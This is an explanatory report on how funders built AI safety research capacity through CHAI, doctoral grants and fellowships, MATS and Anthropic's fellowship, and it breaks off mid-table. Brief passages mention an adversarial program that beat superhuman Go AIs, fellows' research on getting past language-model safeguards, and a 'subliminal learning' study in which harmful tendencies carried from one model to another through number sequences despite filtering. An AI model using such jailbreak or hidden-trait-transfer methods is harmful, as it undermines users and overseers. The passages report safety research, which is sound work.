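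The work on adversarial opponents later led to a CHAI experiment with the board game Go. Gleave, Michael Dennis and others trained a program to look for weaknesses in AI systems that played Go better than any human. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) describes how the program beat them with a silly strategy that no human player would fall for. Gleave and Dennis had both worked on the 2019 paper, so they brought several years of experience with this kind of attack to the Go experiment.

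CHAI had deep learning expertise in 2016, since Abbeel was one of its founding investigators. Its early preference for theory therefore looks more like a choice, so a lack of trained students may not be what held experiments back.

The centre was publishing many papers by the time experiments were common. *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) counts 54 in the 18 months to December 2021, and Russell's 2023 report counts 32 by student researchers in the following reporting year. These totals include plenty of work on ordinary reinforcement learning and on recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media. CHAI considers recommender systems an early example of machines pursuing the wrong objective. A count limited to work on the risk of losing control of advanced AI would be lower.

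### Who graduated and where they went

In September 2020, CHAI had roughly 25 PhD students, nine faculty investigators and 18 affiliated faculty. Russell's 2022 report repeats these figures word for word, so it should not count as a second measurement of them. It adds that eight graduate students joined between July 2020 and December 2021.

CHAI's reports and its staff page together show at least 16 people who appear to have finished doctorates with substantial training from the centre or its professors. The table gives the latest job that CHAI lists for each of them, which may be out of date:

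| Kind of job | Graduates |
|---|---|
| Professor | Dorsa Sadigh (Stanford), Jaime Fernández Fisac (Princeton), Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT), Andrea Bajcsy (Carnegie Mellon) |
| Researcher at a company | Rohin Shah, Michael Dennis and Scott Emmons (Google DeepMind), Olivia Watkins and Sam Toyer (OpenAI), Smitha Milli (Meta), Thanard Kurutach (Cruise, a self-driving car company) |
| Nonprofit working on AI safety | Adam Gleave and Vael Gates (FAR.AI), Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety) |
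| Other | Thomas Krendl Gilbert (chief executive of Hortus AI), Paria Rashidinejad (postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley) |

Two more former students, Daniel Filan and Lawrence Chan, left for the research training programme MATS and the AI evaluation group METR, respectively. CHAI's page still lists both as doctoral students.

Russell reports the centre's own count of six students who finished PhDs in 2020 and 2021, but the correct number seems to be five. The count includes Karthika Mohan, who went to Oregon State University, but she had been a postdoctoral researcher at CHAI and already had a doctorate from UCLA.

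CHAI also takes a broad view of whom it counts as its own. Sadigh began a doctorate in another professor's laboratory in 2012, became involved with CHAI through a collaboration with Dragan, and finished in 2017. CHAI can claim some influence on Sadigh's later research, but it did not recruit Sadigh into AI. The first people in the table to start after the launch and finish were Milli (2017 to 2022) and Hendrycks (2018 to 2022).

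Several of the graduates work mainly on robotics, self-driving cars or the social effects of algorithms rather than the dangers of advanced AI. Russell argued in 2020 that much of this work was relevant, counting 33 of Sadigh's 44 papers since July 2016 and 12 of Fisac's 21 as directly related to CHAI's goals. Building a robot that learns what a nearby driver wants involves a small version of the alignment problem, but it is unclear whether solving it helps with a much more capable system. Gavin Leech's estimate of the academic contribution was so uncertain for the same reason.

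The four professors most clearly distinguish CHAI from Hutter's group, whose best-known students all went to industry. Hadfield-Menell's appointment may have been especially significant because, as far as CHAI knew, he was the first person a major university hired after a job talk focused on the risks of misaligned AI.

The professors have begun to train others. Erdem Bıyık finished a PhD under Sadigh at Stanford in 2022, came to CHAI as a postdoctoral researcher and then became a professor at the University of Southern California. Julian Yocum studied under Hadfield-Menell at MIT and started a doctorate at CHAI in 2024. These are only two people, but their careers show that the last step of a PhD pipeline is starting to work.

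More of the 16 graduates went to companies than to universities, and five joined Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Those five can work with systems that few universities could afford to build.

### CHAI in 2026

In September 2026 CHAI's website listed 20 PhD students and one master's student. Of the PhD students, two had started in 2019, five in 2020, three in 2021, four in 2022, two in 2023, three in 2024 and one in 2025. The real number is probably a little different. The page still listed one student who started in 2022 as a first-year, and some students who started in 2019 or 2020 may have finished.

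CHAI seems to be taking fewer students than in 2020. People who have left would mostly come from the older groups, so counting them would make the decline look steeper, but CHAI may not have added all its recent arrivals to the page. Russell had planned only a modest increase in PhD students in 2020, and he reported just two new graduate students in the year to April 2023.

The centre has broadened its faculty. Emma Pierson and Serina Chang, both now Berkeley professors, work largely on health and on social questions such as inequality. Other members work on problems closer to the centre's original aim. Ben Plaut, a postdoctoral researcher, studies how AI systems handle unfamiliar inputs and looks for safety methods that researchers can test on current systems and that might also work on much more advanced ones.

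CHAI's progress has become harder to follow from outside. In September 2026, the latest annual report on its website covered the period ending in May 2023, so there is no recent public count of graduates or papers to compare with the earlier ones. Open Philanthropy's five-year funding renewal, made in January 2021, would have run out around the start of 2026. CHAI was still recruiting in March 2026, when 80,000 Hours' *University of California, Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* listed two open jobs there.

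Safety research at Berkeley no longer depends on CHAI alone. Jacob Steinhardt, who is affiliated with the centre, runs a separate laboratory with its own graduate students. In June, BAIR (2026) announced its new PhD graduates and listed AI safety among their fields, alongside robotics and computer vision.

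## Grants to professors and fellowships for PhD students

Founding a centre takes a professor like Stuart Russell who wants to run one. A funder can also pay for doctoral research in existing laboratories, either by giving a professor a grant to support some students or by paying the students directly. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) made small grants to researchers in 2015. Open Philanthropy made much larger grants to professors in 2017 and started a fellowship for PhD students the next year.

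### FLI's grants in 2015

In January 2015, after the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, Elon Musk promised the institute $10 million for research. Nearly 300 teams applied for the first grants, according to FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. FLI chose 37 of them and planned to give them about $7 million over up to three years, though its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives a total of $6.5 million. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 because there were more good proposals than Musk's money would cover. It considered this the first grant competition explicitly meant to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety.

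Some of the winners were senior computer scientists. Thomas Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, wanted to build systems that could cope with "unknown unknowns", situations their designers had not thought of. Most systems choose the action with the best expected result. Dietterich's systems would first rule out unsafe actions, allowing for what they didn't know, and then choose the best of the remaining actions. Paul Christiano, still a doctoral student, won a grant to study systems that act on a prediction of what a human operator would have done.

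The grants were too small to pay for many students. Nick Bostrom's new centre at Oxford got $1.5 million, which left about $5.5 million for the other 36 teams, or roughly $150,000 each, about $50,000 a year over three years. When Open Philanthropy reviewed the grants a year and a half into the projects, it was surprised that many had budgets averaging around $60,000 a year, less than it expected one graduate student to cost.

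FLI told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and it capped overhead, the share a university takes for buildings and administration, at 15%. It also had to pay out Musk's money in equal yearly amounts, so it issued a three-year grant as three one-year grants. This made it harder for professors to plan their hiring. A doctorate takes about five years, so admitting a student on money that had to be reissued every year would be a risk.

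Several strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between the competition's two rounds. Open Philanthropy had not discussed their reasons with them, but it suspected that low budgets were partly to blame and might also partly explain why deep learning was under-represented among the winners. If so, the budgets kept out some of the people whose skills AI safety most needed.

Open Philanthropy's review was mildly favourable. Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run the competition before joining Open Philanthropy, thought four of the projects were especially likely to help the field grow. Nine others seemed to him good enough for Open Philanthropy to consider funding and unlikely to have happened without the grants. Eight grants went to people or organisations in the effective altruism movement who would probably have done something similar anyway. Dewey had not studied the projects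 in depth and had little confidence in these judgments.

In the review, Open Philanthropy also said it had become more worried that researchers would get grants of this kind by describing their existing work as relevant to AI safety, then carry on as before. It named no projects because it did not want to damage reputations based on rough impressions. FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers from the grants and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended, but those totals do not separate new work from relabelled work.

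Jacob Steinhardt organised one of the workshops at a major machine learning conference in 2016, and it seemed to Open Philanthropy to have helped build the field. Another possible benefit was that Russell persuaded the National Science Foundation to include similar language in one of its calls for proposals. A small grant could help bring people together or make a subject more respectable, even if it couldn't fund a student's doctorate.

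### Open Philanthropy's grants in 2017

Open Philanthropy's grants to professors in 2017 were large enough to support several students for four years:

| Professors | University | Four-year total | Graduate students | Professors' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percy Liang | Stanford | $1,337,600 | About three | About 20% of research time |
| Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan | Berkeley | $1,450,016 | Four | About 20% each |
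| Yoshua Bengio and co-investigators | Montreal | $1,600,000 | Not specified | Not specified |
| Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup | McGill | $800,000 | Not specified | Not specified |

The Stanford grant works out to about $111,000 per student per year and the Berkeley grant to about $91,000. These figures overstate the cost per student because the grants also supported the professors' research. Both grants were still much closer than FLI's to the cost of running a small research group.

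Before choosing Liang for a larger grant, Open Philanthropy gave him $25,000 in March 2017 so that he could spend time discussing what that grant might fund. Open Philanthropy reports that he then proposed research on several topics, including defences against adversarial attacks, systems that can detect when their outputs are uncertain, and ways for people to set a system's goals in ordinary language. Two of its technical advisors read the proposal and were largely positive, though they disagreed with Liang, and with each other, about parts of it.

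Open Philanthropy decided not to settle these disagreements in advance. Dewey had doubted one line of research until Liang persuaded him that it was likely to be useful, and it seemed better to keep talking than to fix an agenda. Liang thought his group could make progress that experiments would confirm. He also thought the general principles were reasonably likely to apply to much more advanced AI, though he admitted that this would be far harder to check.

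Training students was an explicit purpose of the Stanford grant. Open Philanthropy planned to decide on a renewal partly by how well Liang's programme had brought students into the field. It later gave Liang another $1.5 million over three years, about 50% more per year than before, again hoping to build a pipeline. Liang had already supervised Steinhardt, so Open Philanthropy had good reason to think that a student worried about AI safety could do well in his group.

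Levine and Dragan's Berkeley project was clearly linked to older worries about AI. They planned to study how a badly specified objective can make a robot misbehave in obvious or subtle ways. As with Stanford, Open Philanthropy left them free to change direction. It was already supporting Dragan through the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI).

The main argument for funding Montreal was that researchers who learned about AI safety there would take that knowledge with them when they left. Open Philanthropy (2017) understood that many of the most talented machine learning researchers spent time in Bengio's laboratory before moving to other universities or to companies. Bengio, who had played down the danger from AI when David Krueger was his student, was now excited to take part.

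Bengio's laboratory was already fairly well funded. He said he could use only $400,000 a year productively for safety research, and Open Philanthropy gave him that full amount. The grant probably mattered more because it gave the laboratory's students a reason to consider safety research than because of the extra money. In his 2017 talk on Open Philanthropy's strategy, Dewey said that more students would join the Montreal institute that autumn and that he hoped to get them involved.

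Open Philanthropy said it would probably not renew Bengio's grant if he spent half or more of the money on research directions it did not find particularly promising. It was generous to accept paying for some such research, but a funder that wanted a leading professor's students to explore a new field could hardly have dictated every project.

These grants also took a lot of staff time. Dewey said they were based on relationships, because Open Philanthropy's interests were unusual and hard to explain without long conversations with professors and students. Repeating these conversations at fifty universities would have been difficult.

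The grants to professors came to about $5.2 million, slightly less than CHAI's first grant. They were a small part of what Open Philanthropy spent on AI that year. Karnofsky, in *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, put the total at about $40 million, of which $30 million went to OpenAI. So although Open Philanthropy talked about building a pipeline, it gave almost six times as much to one company's laboratory as to these university groups. (OpenAI was then a nonprofit.)

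### The Open Phil AI Fellowship

Until 2018, Open Philanthropy supported students mainly through their professors, so a student whose professor had no interest in AI safety was unlikely to benefit. Dewey expected many of the best ideas to come from PhD students who started thinking about the subject early and had time to try different approaches. Fellowships were already a common way to support machine learning students, but Open Philanthropy had never run a fellowship program, and Dewey expected to have to experiment.

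The terms were good. According to Open Philanthropy's *AI Fellowship*, each fellow got the following every year until the end of the fifth year of the PhD, with a chance of renewal after that:

- a $40,000 stipend;
- $10,000 for travel, equipment and other research costs;
- tuition and fees.

Students in any year of a PhD, or about to start one, could apply from any country, even if they already had funding.

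Fellows could take the money to another research group or university, or pause it during an internship. Open Philanthropy did not restrict where they interned and claimed no rights over their inventions. It also promised to try to keep supporting fellows who wanted to leave academia and work independently. A student paid from a professor's grant can do little of this, because the money stays with the professor.

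Applicants sent a CV, up to three letters of recommendation and a two-page statement about their research. Open Philanthropy's staff and outside machine learning researchers read the statements. They looked for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in making the long-term effects of AI "a central focus" of the applicant's research. On the later application page, Open Philanthropy said more directly that it wanted applicants interested in research that makes a global catastrophe caused by AI less likely.

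Applicants did not have to be working on AI safety already. Their statement could either describe research that Open Philanthropy considered directly valuable or show careful thinking about how their research related to the risks. Open Philanthropy thought it could learn more from a student's reasons than from their immediate plans, and it let fellows change topics freely within AI. A member of its AI staff said publicly that most of the fellows were not early-career AI safety researchers. Open Philanthropy was therefore betting that able people would move towards safety if they had time, money and the company of others who cared about it. It planned to bring the fellows together once or twice a year.

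It chose five classes:

| Class | Applicants | Fellows | Estimated total | Cost per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | More than 180 | 7 | $1,245,000 | $178,000 |
| 2019 | More than 175 | 8 | $2,325,000 | $291,000 |
| 2020 | More than 380 | 10 | $2,300,000 | $230,000 |
| 2021 | 397 | 4 or 5 | $1,000,000 or $1,300,000 | $250,000 or $260,000 |
| 2022 | Not published | 11 | $1,840,000 | $167,000 |

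The class of 2021 almost certainly had five members. Open Philanthropy announced "four" fellows but described five, and Good Ventures lists five and the higher total. For 2018, Good Ventures gives a lower figure, $1,135,000, as the amount Open Philanthropy recommended. All the totals are estimates because future tuition and exchange rates were uncertain.

The cost per fellow depended heavily on how far along the students were. Five years of the stipend and research money come to $250,000 before tuition, so the 2018 average of $178,000 would cover three and a half years at most. Some fellows in that class were well into their doctorates. The 2022 figure is low because Open Philanthropy split the cost of five of those fellows equally with FLI, so it was paying for the equivalent of eight and a half people, at about $216,000 each.

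Open Philanthropy supported 41 students with about $9 million in total, less than a third of what it had given OpenAI in 2017. In 2019, the least selective year with published figures, fewer than one in twenty applicants succeeded.

Of the 41 fellows, 12 were at Berkeley and 11 at Stanford. Most of the others were at equally well-known universities, such as MIT and Oxford. Students like these can usually find funding for a doctorate, so critics doubted how much difference the fellowship made. Even a student with their own funding generally needs to work on something that excites their supervisor, or the supervisor will have little reason to help. One observer suspected that Open Philanthropy was really buying prestige for AI safety.

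This is partly true, since the fellowship probably created few new places in machine learning departments. But prestige had some value to a field that many academics considered fringe. A student at Stanford who wanted to work on safety could point to a competitive award. Fellows could also leave with the money if their supervisor lost interest, which gave them a stronger position even if they never left.

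In 2018 Open Philanthropy also gave two AI researchers scholarships outside the fellowship, totaling about $159,000 over two years. It described these as part of an effort to build up technical AI safety by supporting qualified researchers who shared its values. The scholarships had a narrower purpose than the fellowship and attracted far less attention.

### What the fellows worked on

Open Philanthropy's list of promising topics had three main groups. *Reward learning* means getting a system to learn what people want. *Reliability* means getting it to behave well in unfamiliar or hostile conditions. *Interpretability* means working out what is going on inside it. The table compares the research of the 2018 fellows, as Open Philanthropy described it when they were chosen, with those topics:

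| Fellow | University | Research in 2018 | Closest topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aditi Raghunathan | Stanford | Systems that are provably reliable and fair, even under attack | Reliability |
| Felix Berkenkamp | ETH Zurich | Robots that learn by themselves without breaking safety limits | Reliability |
| Ruth Fong | Oxford | Understanding and improving what deep networks represent internally | Interpretability |
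| Jon Gauthier | MIT | How people learn language, and better objectives for language systems | Reward learning, loosely |
| Chris Maddison | Oxford | Mathematical tools for training large, flexible models | None obvious |
| Michael Janner | Berkeley | Giving machines people's flexible problem-solving ability | None obvious |
| Noam Brown | Carnegie Mellon | Strategic reasoning when players have hidden information | None obvious |

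Three of the seven were doing research clearly relevant to safety, and Gauthier's was arguably relevant. The other three were mainly working on making AI more capable, two of them with great success. Brown had applied his research to Libratus, the first AI to beat top professionals at no-limit poker, and Maddison was a founding member of the project behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program.

Choosing such people made sense if they later turned to safety, but could have done harm if the money only helped them build stronger systems faster. The class pages describe the fellows only at the time of selection, so they do not show how many of the seven stayed with safety or moved into it. By 2020, Maddison was co-supervising Dami Choi at the University of Toronto, and Choi won a fellowship that year for work on making the training of neural networks faster, more reliable and easier to interpret.

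Later classes were just as mixed for a while. Open Philanthropy's 2019 fellows included Smitha Milli, who studied how a system can learn what people want when their behaviour is not fully rational, and Aidan Gomez, who worked on scaling neural networks towards trillions of parameters but was also interested in the risks of machine learning. The 2020 fellows included Dan Hendrycks, who was building tests of whether models share human values, Cody Coleman, who was trying to make state-of-the-art models cheaper to produce, and Ethan Perez, who wanted to train systems to answer questions that people cannot. Perez's question is close to the problem of scalable oversight, because nobody can simply mark such answers right or wrong.

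The balance had changed by 2022. The word "alignment", or a form of it, appeared in none of the 2018 profiles, in one profile in each of the next three classes, and in seven of eleven in 2022. This measure is crude, because the word had become more fashionable and one of the seven profiles used it for matching machine reasoning to human reasoning. Open Philanthropy also shared the cost of five of the 2022 fellows with FLI, which may have tilted the class towards safety. Even so, the word appeared in the profiles of three of the six fellows whom Open Philanthropy funded alone, a much higher share than in earlier classes.

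Some of the change came from the other efforts to build a pipeline. Six of the 2022 fellows had studied or interned at CHAI or were working with its professors. Krueger was supervising two more fellows, Lauro Langosco and Usman Anwar, at Cambridge. Steinhardt, by then a professor at Berkeley, had supervised or co-supervised three fellows in the 2020 and 2021 classes. Krueger and Steinhardt had both done their doctorates when few people in their departments cared about AI safety, and now their students could win funding to work on it.

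Two of the CHAI graduates who went on to AI safety nonprofits, Hendrycks and Adam Gleave, had been fellows. Their careers are weak evidence about the fellowship's effect, because both were committed to safety before they won it and might well have ended up in similar jobs without it. Gleave won it only in the fifth year of a doctorate.

Open Philanthropy has not chosen a new class of fellows since 2022. Its application page says the fellowship is "on pause until further notice" and gives no reason. While the fellowship was open, Open Philanthropy automatically considered its applicants for a broader early-career programme that could also pay for graduate study.

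### The Vitalik Buterin fellowship

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) began its own doctoral fellowship in 2021, named after Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. According to FLI's *Technical PhD Fellowships*, the fellowship pays tuition and fees for five years, a $40,000 stipend at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada, and $10,000 for research expenses. FLI also refunds shortlisted applicants' fees for applying to up to five PhD programmes.

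The money is almost the same as Open Philanthropy's, but the conditions are much stricter. Fellows must work on "AI existential safety", meaning research on how AI could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, and how to prevent this. Interpretability counts to the extent that it helps researchers judge whether a system might cause such a catastrophe. Preventing self-driving car crashes does not count by itself, nor does making AI more capable. Several of Open Philanthropy's fellows would have struggled to qualify with the projects they had when chosen.

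FLI lists 15 winners: eight in the class of 2022, three in 2023, and two each in 2024 and 2025. One, Zhijing Jin, is now an assistant professor at Toronto, and FLI credits Jin's laboratory with a series of papers on language model safety. Others studied the limits of training models on human feedback, or how to get past the safeguards on language models. Much of this is experimental work on real systems.

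FLI also tries to influence where fellows work afterwards. FLI considers it bad for humanity when a fellow joins a company that is racing to build human-level AI without pushing for strong binding regulation, even if the job is on a safety team. It names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Fellows who take such a job within two years must donate half their pay, including stock options, to charity.

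Grants to professors and fellowships for PhD students could keep more graduates in universities, where they can train students, but away from the most advanced AI systems. Open Philanthropy let its fellows decide whether to stay in academia.

To get the fellowship, a student needed a place on a PhD programme and an adviser who would confirm to FLI that they supported the student's work on existential safety. The adviser requirement was the most disputed condition. It protected students from arriving with a grant and finding that their professor considered the subject a waste of time, as many professors did when Krueger was a student. It also made it harder for a fellow to take the money and study something else.

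Some safety researchers objected that this leaves too much to academic taste. They wanted funders to support people looking for entirely new approaches to the hardest alignment problems. They argued that no journal or conference specialises in judging such work, so a student who has to please a professor will drift towards whatever machine learning researchers already know how to publish. They thought FLI's request for a technical specification of the research made this worse, because nobody can specify an idea they have not had yet.

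The objectors also doubted that a professor's promise was reliable. A professor has an incentive to say yes to a student who comes with five years of funding, whatever happens later. One critic knew something about roughly a dozen professors in FLI's network and guessed that one or two would happily support a truly exploratory student. Another could recommend three or four, provided the professors agreed at the start that the student did not have to publish.

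Defenders of the doctorate answered that guaranteed funding and a hands-off supervisor give a student several years to try risky ideas, with more security than most independent researchers have. Supervisors also want their students to succeed, and the pressure to publish teaches students to explain their work to people outside the field. A lonely student could work from one of the AI safety offices in cities such as Berkeley, Boston and London.

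Both sides have a point, because they have different kinds of research in mind. Someone who wants to rethink the foundations of alignment may gain little from a machine learning professor, and might do better working with a mathematician or alone. Someone who wants to run experiments needs a person who can tell a sound result from a lucky one, and it is worth getting that person's agreement. Open Philanthropy's fellows could leave their supervisor and keep their funding, but they still had to find another supervisor to finish a doctorate.

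### Doctoral fellowships in 2026

Neither the Open Philanthropy fellowship nor the Buterin fellowship is taking new students at the end of 2026. Open Philanthropy has not announced when its fellowship will reopen. The last deadline for the Buterin fellowship was 21 November 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Fellowships*, FLI is not accepting applications in the autumn of 2026 while it reconsiders the direction of its programmes, and it has no timetable for resuming them. The pause also covers its fellowships for PhD students working on US-China AI governance.

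Both funders committed to several years of support for students who already hold a fellowship, but new students have to seek funding from a supervisor's grants, their university or a general science fellowship like those several CHAI students won.

AI companies have also begun to offer fellowships, though not necessarily for doctorates. OpenAI's safety fellowship, which took applications until 3 May 2026, offers a monthly stipend, computing power and mentoring. OpenAI puts research ability ahead of credentials when choosing fellows. They get credits for using its models but no access to its internal systems, and must produce something substantial by the end, such as a paper or a dataset. A doctoral student might find the mentoring and computing power useful, but would still need other funding for the degree.

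## How fast trained researchers arrived, and by which routes

A funder can approve a doctoral grant in a few months, but the student needs about five years to finish. The money that reached universities from 2016 therefore could not produce many new graduates before the early 2020s. Meanwhile, companies and nonprofits set up programmes that trained people in a year or less.

### From a grant to a graduate

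Take an imaginary research centre that gets its funding in August 2016. Departments have already chosen that autumn's students, so the centre's first five start in autumn 2017. Suppose that it admits five more every year, that a degree takes exactly five years, and that 80% of students finish:

| Students start | Students finish | New graduates | Total graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2022 | 4 | 4 |
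| 2018 | 2023 | 4 | 8 |
| 2019 | 2024 | 4 | 12 |
| 2020 | 2025 | 4 | 16 |
| 2021 | 2026 | 4 | 20 |

The first four people graduate almost six years after the grant, and a bigger grant would not make this happen sooner. A centre that admitted ten students a year would have 40 graduates by 2026, but none before 2022. The assumptions are fairly optimistic. If degrees take six years, the total by 2026 falls to 16, and if they take five years but only 60% of students finish, it falls to 15.

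The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) kept roughly to this schedule. Among the students who started after its launch, the first finished in 2022. Training successors takes longer. If a 2022 graduate immediately became a professor and took on a student in autumn 2023, that student would finish in 2028, twelve years after the grant.

PhD students publish research before they finish their degrees. The imaginary centre would have about 15 students by autumn 2019, the year deep learning experiments became prominent at CHAI. A funder who mainly wanted experiments would therefore wait about three years instead of six.

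AI safety can get trained researchers sooner when students already partway through a PhD switch to it. Someone two years into a five-year degree in 2017 could switch and graduate in 2020, before any of the centre's own recruits. Rohin Shah did almost exactly this at CHAI. The training still takes five years, but another research group has supplied the first two, and the student arrives knowing how to run an experiment. The Open Phil AI Fellowship could use this route because it accepted students in any year of a doctorate.

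A doctoral student who takes up AI safety has to spend time on the new subject and may lose some of their supervisor's goodwill. One student at Imperial College London took part in MATS, a short training programme in AI safety, then went back to turn an idea from it into a thesis project. Another participant told MATS that leaving temporarily for unrelated work had slightly harmed relations with their supervisor. A third planned to pause a doctorate indefinitely for a job at Anthropic, so this route can also take people out of universities.

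### A year at Google or a few months with MIRI

Google had found a quick way to train deep learning researchers before CHAI opened. According to Google, it launched the Google Brain Residency in October 2015, and the first residents arrived the following June. The 27 residents stayed for 12 months (Google, 2018). Applicants could have a bachelor's degree, a doctorate or equivalent experience.

Google compared the residency to a year of a master's or doctoral programme in deep learning. Residents read papers, worked on research projects with Google's researchers and used the company's computers. Google reported that the first class had published more than 30 papers at leading machine learning venues by the end of the year, slightly more than one per resident. By 2019, the programme had grown to nearly 100 residents in nine places (Google, 2019).

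The residents' topics ranged from theory to robotics and music generation, so the programme mostly trained people who could have worked on AI safety but did not. Still, with good colleagues and plenty of computing power, many beginners were able to publish within a year, which suggests that a doctorate is not the only way to train experimenters. It is harder to tell how many could have led a project alone, since they worked alongside Google's researchers. Some used the year to prepare for a doctorate. Melody Guan had planned to study statistics but instead entered Stanford's computer science programme.

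MIRI tried a much smaller program for people who already wanted to work on safety. In June 2018 it received $150,000 (Good Ventures, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program*). The money paid stipends so that programmers and other technical people could leave their jobs and study full time. According to Open Philanthropy, which recommended the grant, MIRI expected each person to need three to six months.

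There was no formal application process. Buck Shlegeris, a software engineer whom MIRI had recently hired, picked people he met while recruiting. Two of the first three had finished by the time he described the results. Both had replicated several deep reinforcement learning papers, rebuilding the published systems and getting them to work. One then found a job in AI safety, and the other became a data scientist who hoped to move into safety later. Replication is good practice because the right answer is already known, but it teaches little about choosing a question. Not much more can be concluded from three people hand-picked for promise.

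MIRI's other programmes in 2018 leaned towards its own mathematics. According to MIRI, the summer programme was more mathematical than the year before and drew more than 170 applications for 30 places, up from 50 for 20. Demand was clearly growing faster than the number of places, at least for short courses. Six research interns also spent ten weeks at MIRI, many of them working on how an AI system could trust the successors it builds.

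### MATS and the Anthropic fellowship

MATS ran its first programme in the winter of 2021–22, shortly before the imaginary centre's first students would have graduated. It matches each participant with an experienced safety researcher. In summer 2026, the basic programme lasted 12 weeks and came with a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing, meals, travel and a research manager. MATS expected about three quarters of participants to continue for another six to twelve months, which would give them nine to fifteen months of training in total, close to the length of Google's residency.

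About 2,200 people applied for that summer and about 120 received offers, roughly one in eighteen, according to MATS (2026). A language model screened out the weakest applications. For experimental research, MATS then gave each applicant a score:

score = 0.50 × research skill + 0.35 × technical skill + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS counts an applicant's research skill in full only if their experience closely matches the work they have applied to do, and multiplies that part of the score by 0.6 if the match is distant. An applicant with 80 points on everything would score 80 with closely related experience and 64 with distantly related experience. The top 600 or so applicants then applied to particular mentors, who ranked them.

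This procedure favours people who have already learned to do research, often at a university. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the share of applicants at doctoral level rose from 20% in the sixth cohort to 28% in the ninth. Among 72 early participants who answered a survey in 2024, a fifth had a PhD and another two fifths had a master's degree. Many participants had spent years in training before they started the programme, which lasts only twelve weeks.

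The results look good, although most of the evidence comes from people who chose to answer surveys. In 2024, 78% of the 72 respondents were working on alignment, either in a job or independently. The respondents made up 46% of the people who had gone through the first four programmes. If none of the others were working on alignment, the true share would be about 36%, so it was probably between 36% and 78%. Over two thirds of respondents had published alignment research, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong.

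MATS has since reported that about 80% of its 446 alumni work directly in AI safety or security. In its analysis of a 2025 survey, MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply and treats the answers as an upper bound on its effect. Of the respondents, 32 said the programme had given them better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. A doctorate also provides all of these, but takes much longer.

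Anthropic's fellowship is even closer to a job. Anthropic planned a six-month pilot for March 2025 with 10 to 15 people, aimed mainly at mid-career technical professionals. By autumn 2026, according to Anthropic, it had shortened the program to four months and taken more than 200 fellows. Applicants don't need a doctorate, publications or machine learning experience. Fellows choose a project suggested by Anthropic's researchers and shape it with a mentor, much as a new doctoral student starts on somebody else's idea.

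One group of fellows studied "subliminal learning". They had a "teacher" model with a preference for owls write sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on them. The student picked up the preference, even though the numbers never referred to owls. The effect appeared only when both models had started from the same base model. Harmful tendencies also carried over, and careful filtering of the data did not remove them. A project like this needs a good idea, a mentor who can judge it and enough computing power for repeated training, but it does not necessarily need a five-year PhD.

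Anthropic's fellows have about $15,000 a month for computing, or $60,000 over four months, while an Open Phil fellow had $10,000 a year for all research costs. More than 65% of Anthropic's fellows have published work from the programme, and more than 35% of those in past cohorts have joined Anthropic full time. The company is therefore training future employees as well as helping the field, and it says many other fellows went on to safety work elsewhere.

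Short programmes still need experienced supervisors, and they grew partly because slower routes had already produced people who could teach. MATS uses about 100 mentors for 120 participants, and alumni got less from mentors who had little time or little mentoring experience. CHAI's early interns depended on doctoral students, who guided their projects through to publication, according to CHAI's *Congradulations to our 2017/2018 Intern Cohorts* (2019).

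Programmes like MATS can also produce teachers. Marius Hobbhahn went through MATS, founded the evaluation nonprofit Apollo Research and returned as a mentor, all within about four years. MATS has moved to three cohorts a year and scheduled its first autumn programme for 28 September to 4 December 2026. If each cohort had 120 people, it would train 360 a year, compared with the imaginary centre's four graduates. Few of the 360 would have a doctoral student's depth, but a field that mainly lacked people to run experiments could do a lot with them.

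### How many papers

The number of safety papers counted depends on whether one searches by organisation or by subject. In 2020 two people compiled a bibliography of research on the safety of transformative AI, partly to help donors compare organisations. They tried to find every formal paper since 2016 from 17 organisations with at least some focus on safety (including MIRI, FHI, CHAI, DeepMind and OpenAI), and found about 360. They also included about 570 other items, such as blog posts and work from elsewhere, but did not claim to have covered these thoroughly.

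The compilers counted a paper only if concern about transformative AI had motivated it, and left out work that researchers would probably have done anyway. They found 92 technical papers from 2019, 73 of them from the listed organisations, and 82 from 2020, 50 of them from those organisations. They could not explain the fall, but it may have come from the pandemic, delays in finding new papers, or a move to blog posts, which rose from 125 to 161.

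Jacob Steinhardt objected that this method missed doctoral students. The bibliography included one 2019 paper that Dan Hendrycks wrote with co-authors at DeepMind, but left out another he wrote that year without DeepMind co-authors, which had four times as many citations and would have topped the 2019 list. Steinhardt also wanted the compilers to add early papers on verification by Eric Wong and Jeremy Cohen, of Zico Kolter's group. Verification means proving that small changes to an input cannot change a network's answer. He saw no clear reason to leave these papers out when the bibliography included similar work that Aditi Raghunathan had done with him and Percy Liang.

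One of the compilers replied that Hendrycks's papers would probably have existed even if nobody had worried about transformative AI, and expected a later review to drop the verification papers as too concerned with near-term problems. Steinhardt answered that the same was true of many DeepMind papers in the bibliography, some of which built directly on Wong's. He also thought the verification papers would have been included if a small group at MIRI had written them. The compiler agreed that the rule should apply equally and was ready to drop most of the DeepMind papers too. This was fair, but it would leave even more useful work uncounted. The compilers were doing this in their spare time and could not judge which technical papers mattered.

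The bibliography is decent evidence of what safety organisations published, but it can't show that doctoral students contributed little. Organisations could send in lists of their papers, while a student with an unconnected supervisor would be found only by luck.

A count made in 2026 started from the papers instead. A language model read the title and abstract of every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, since 2019. It classified 2,328 of the 55,794 papers as AI safety:

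| Year | Papers on AI safety | All papers accepted | Safety as a share of all |
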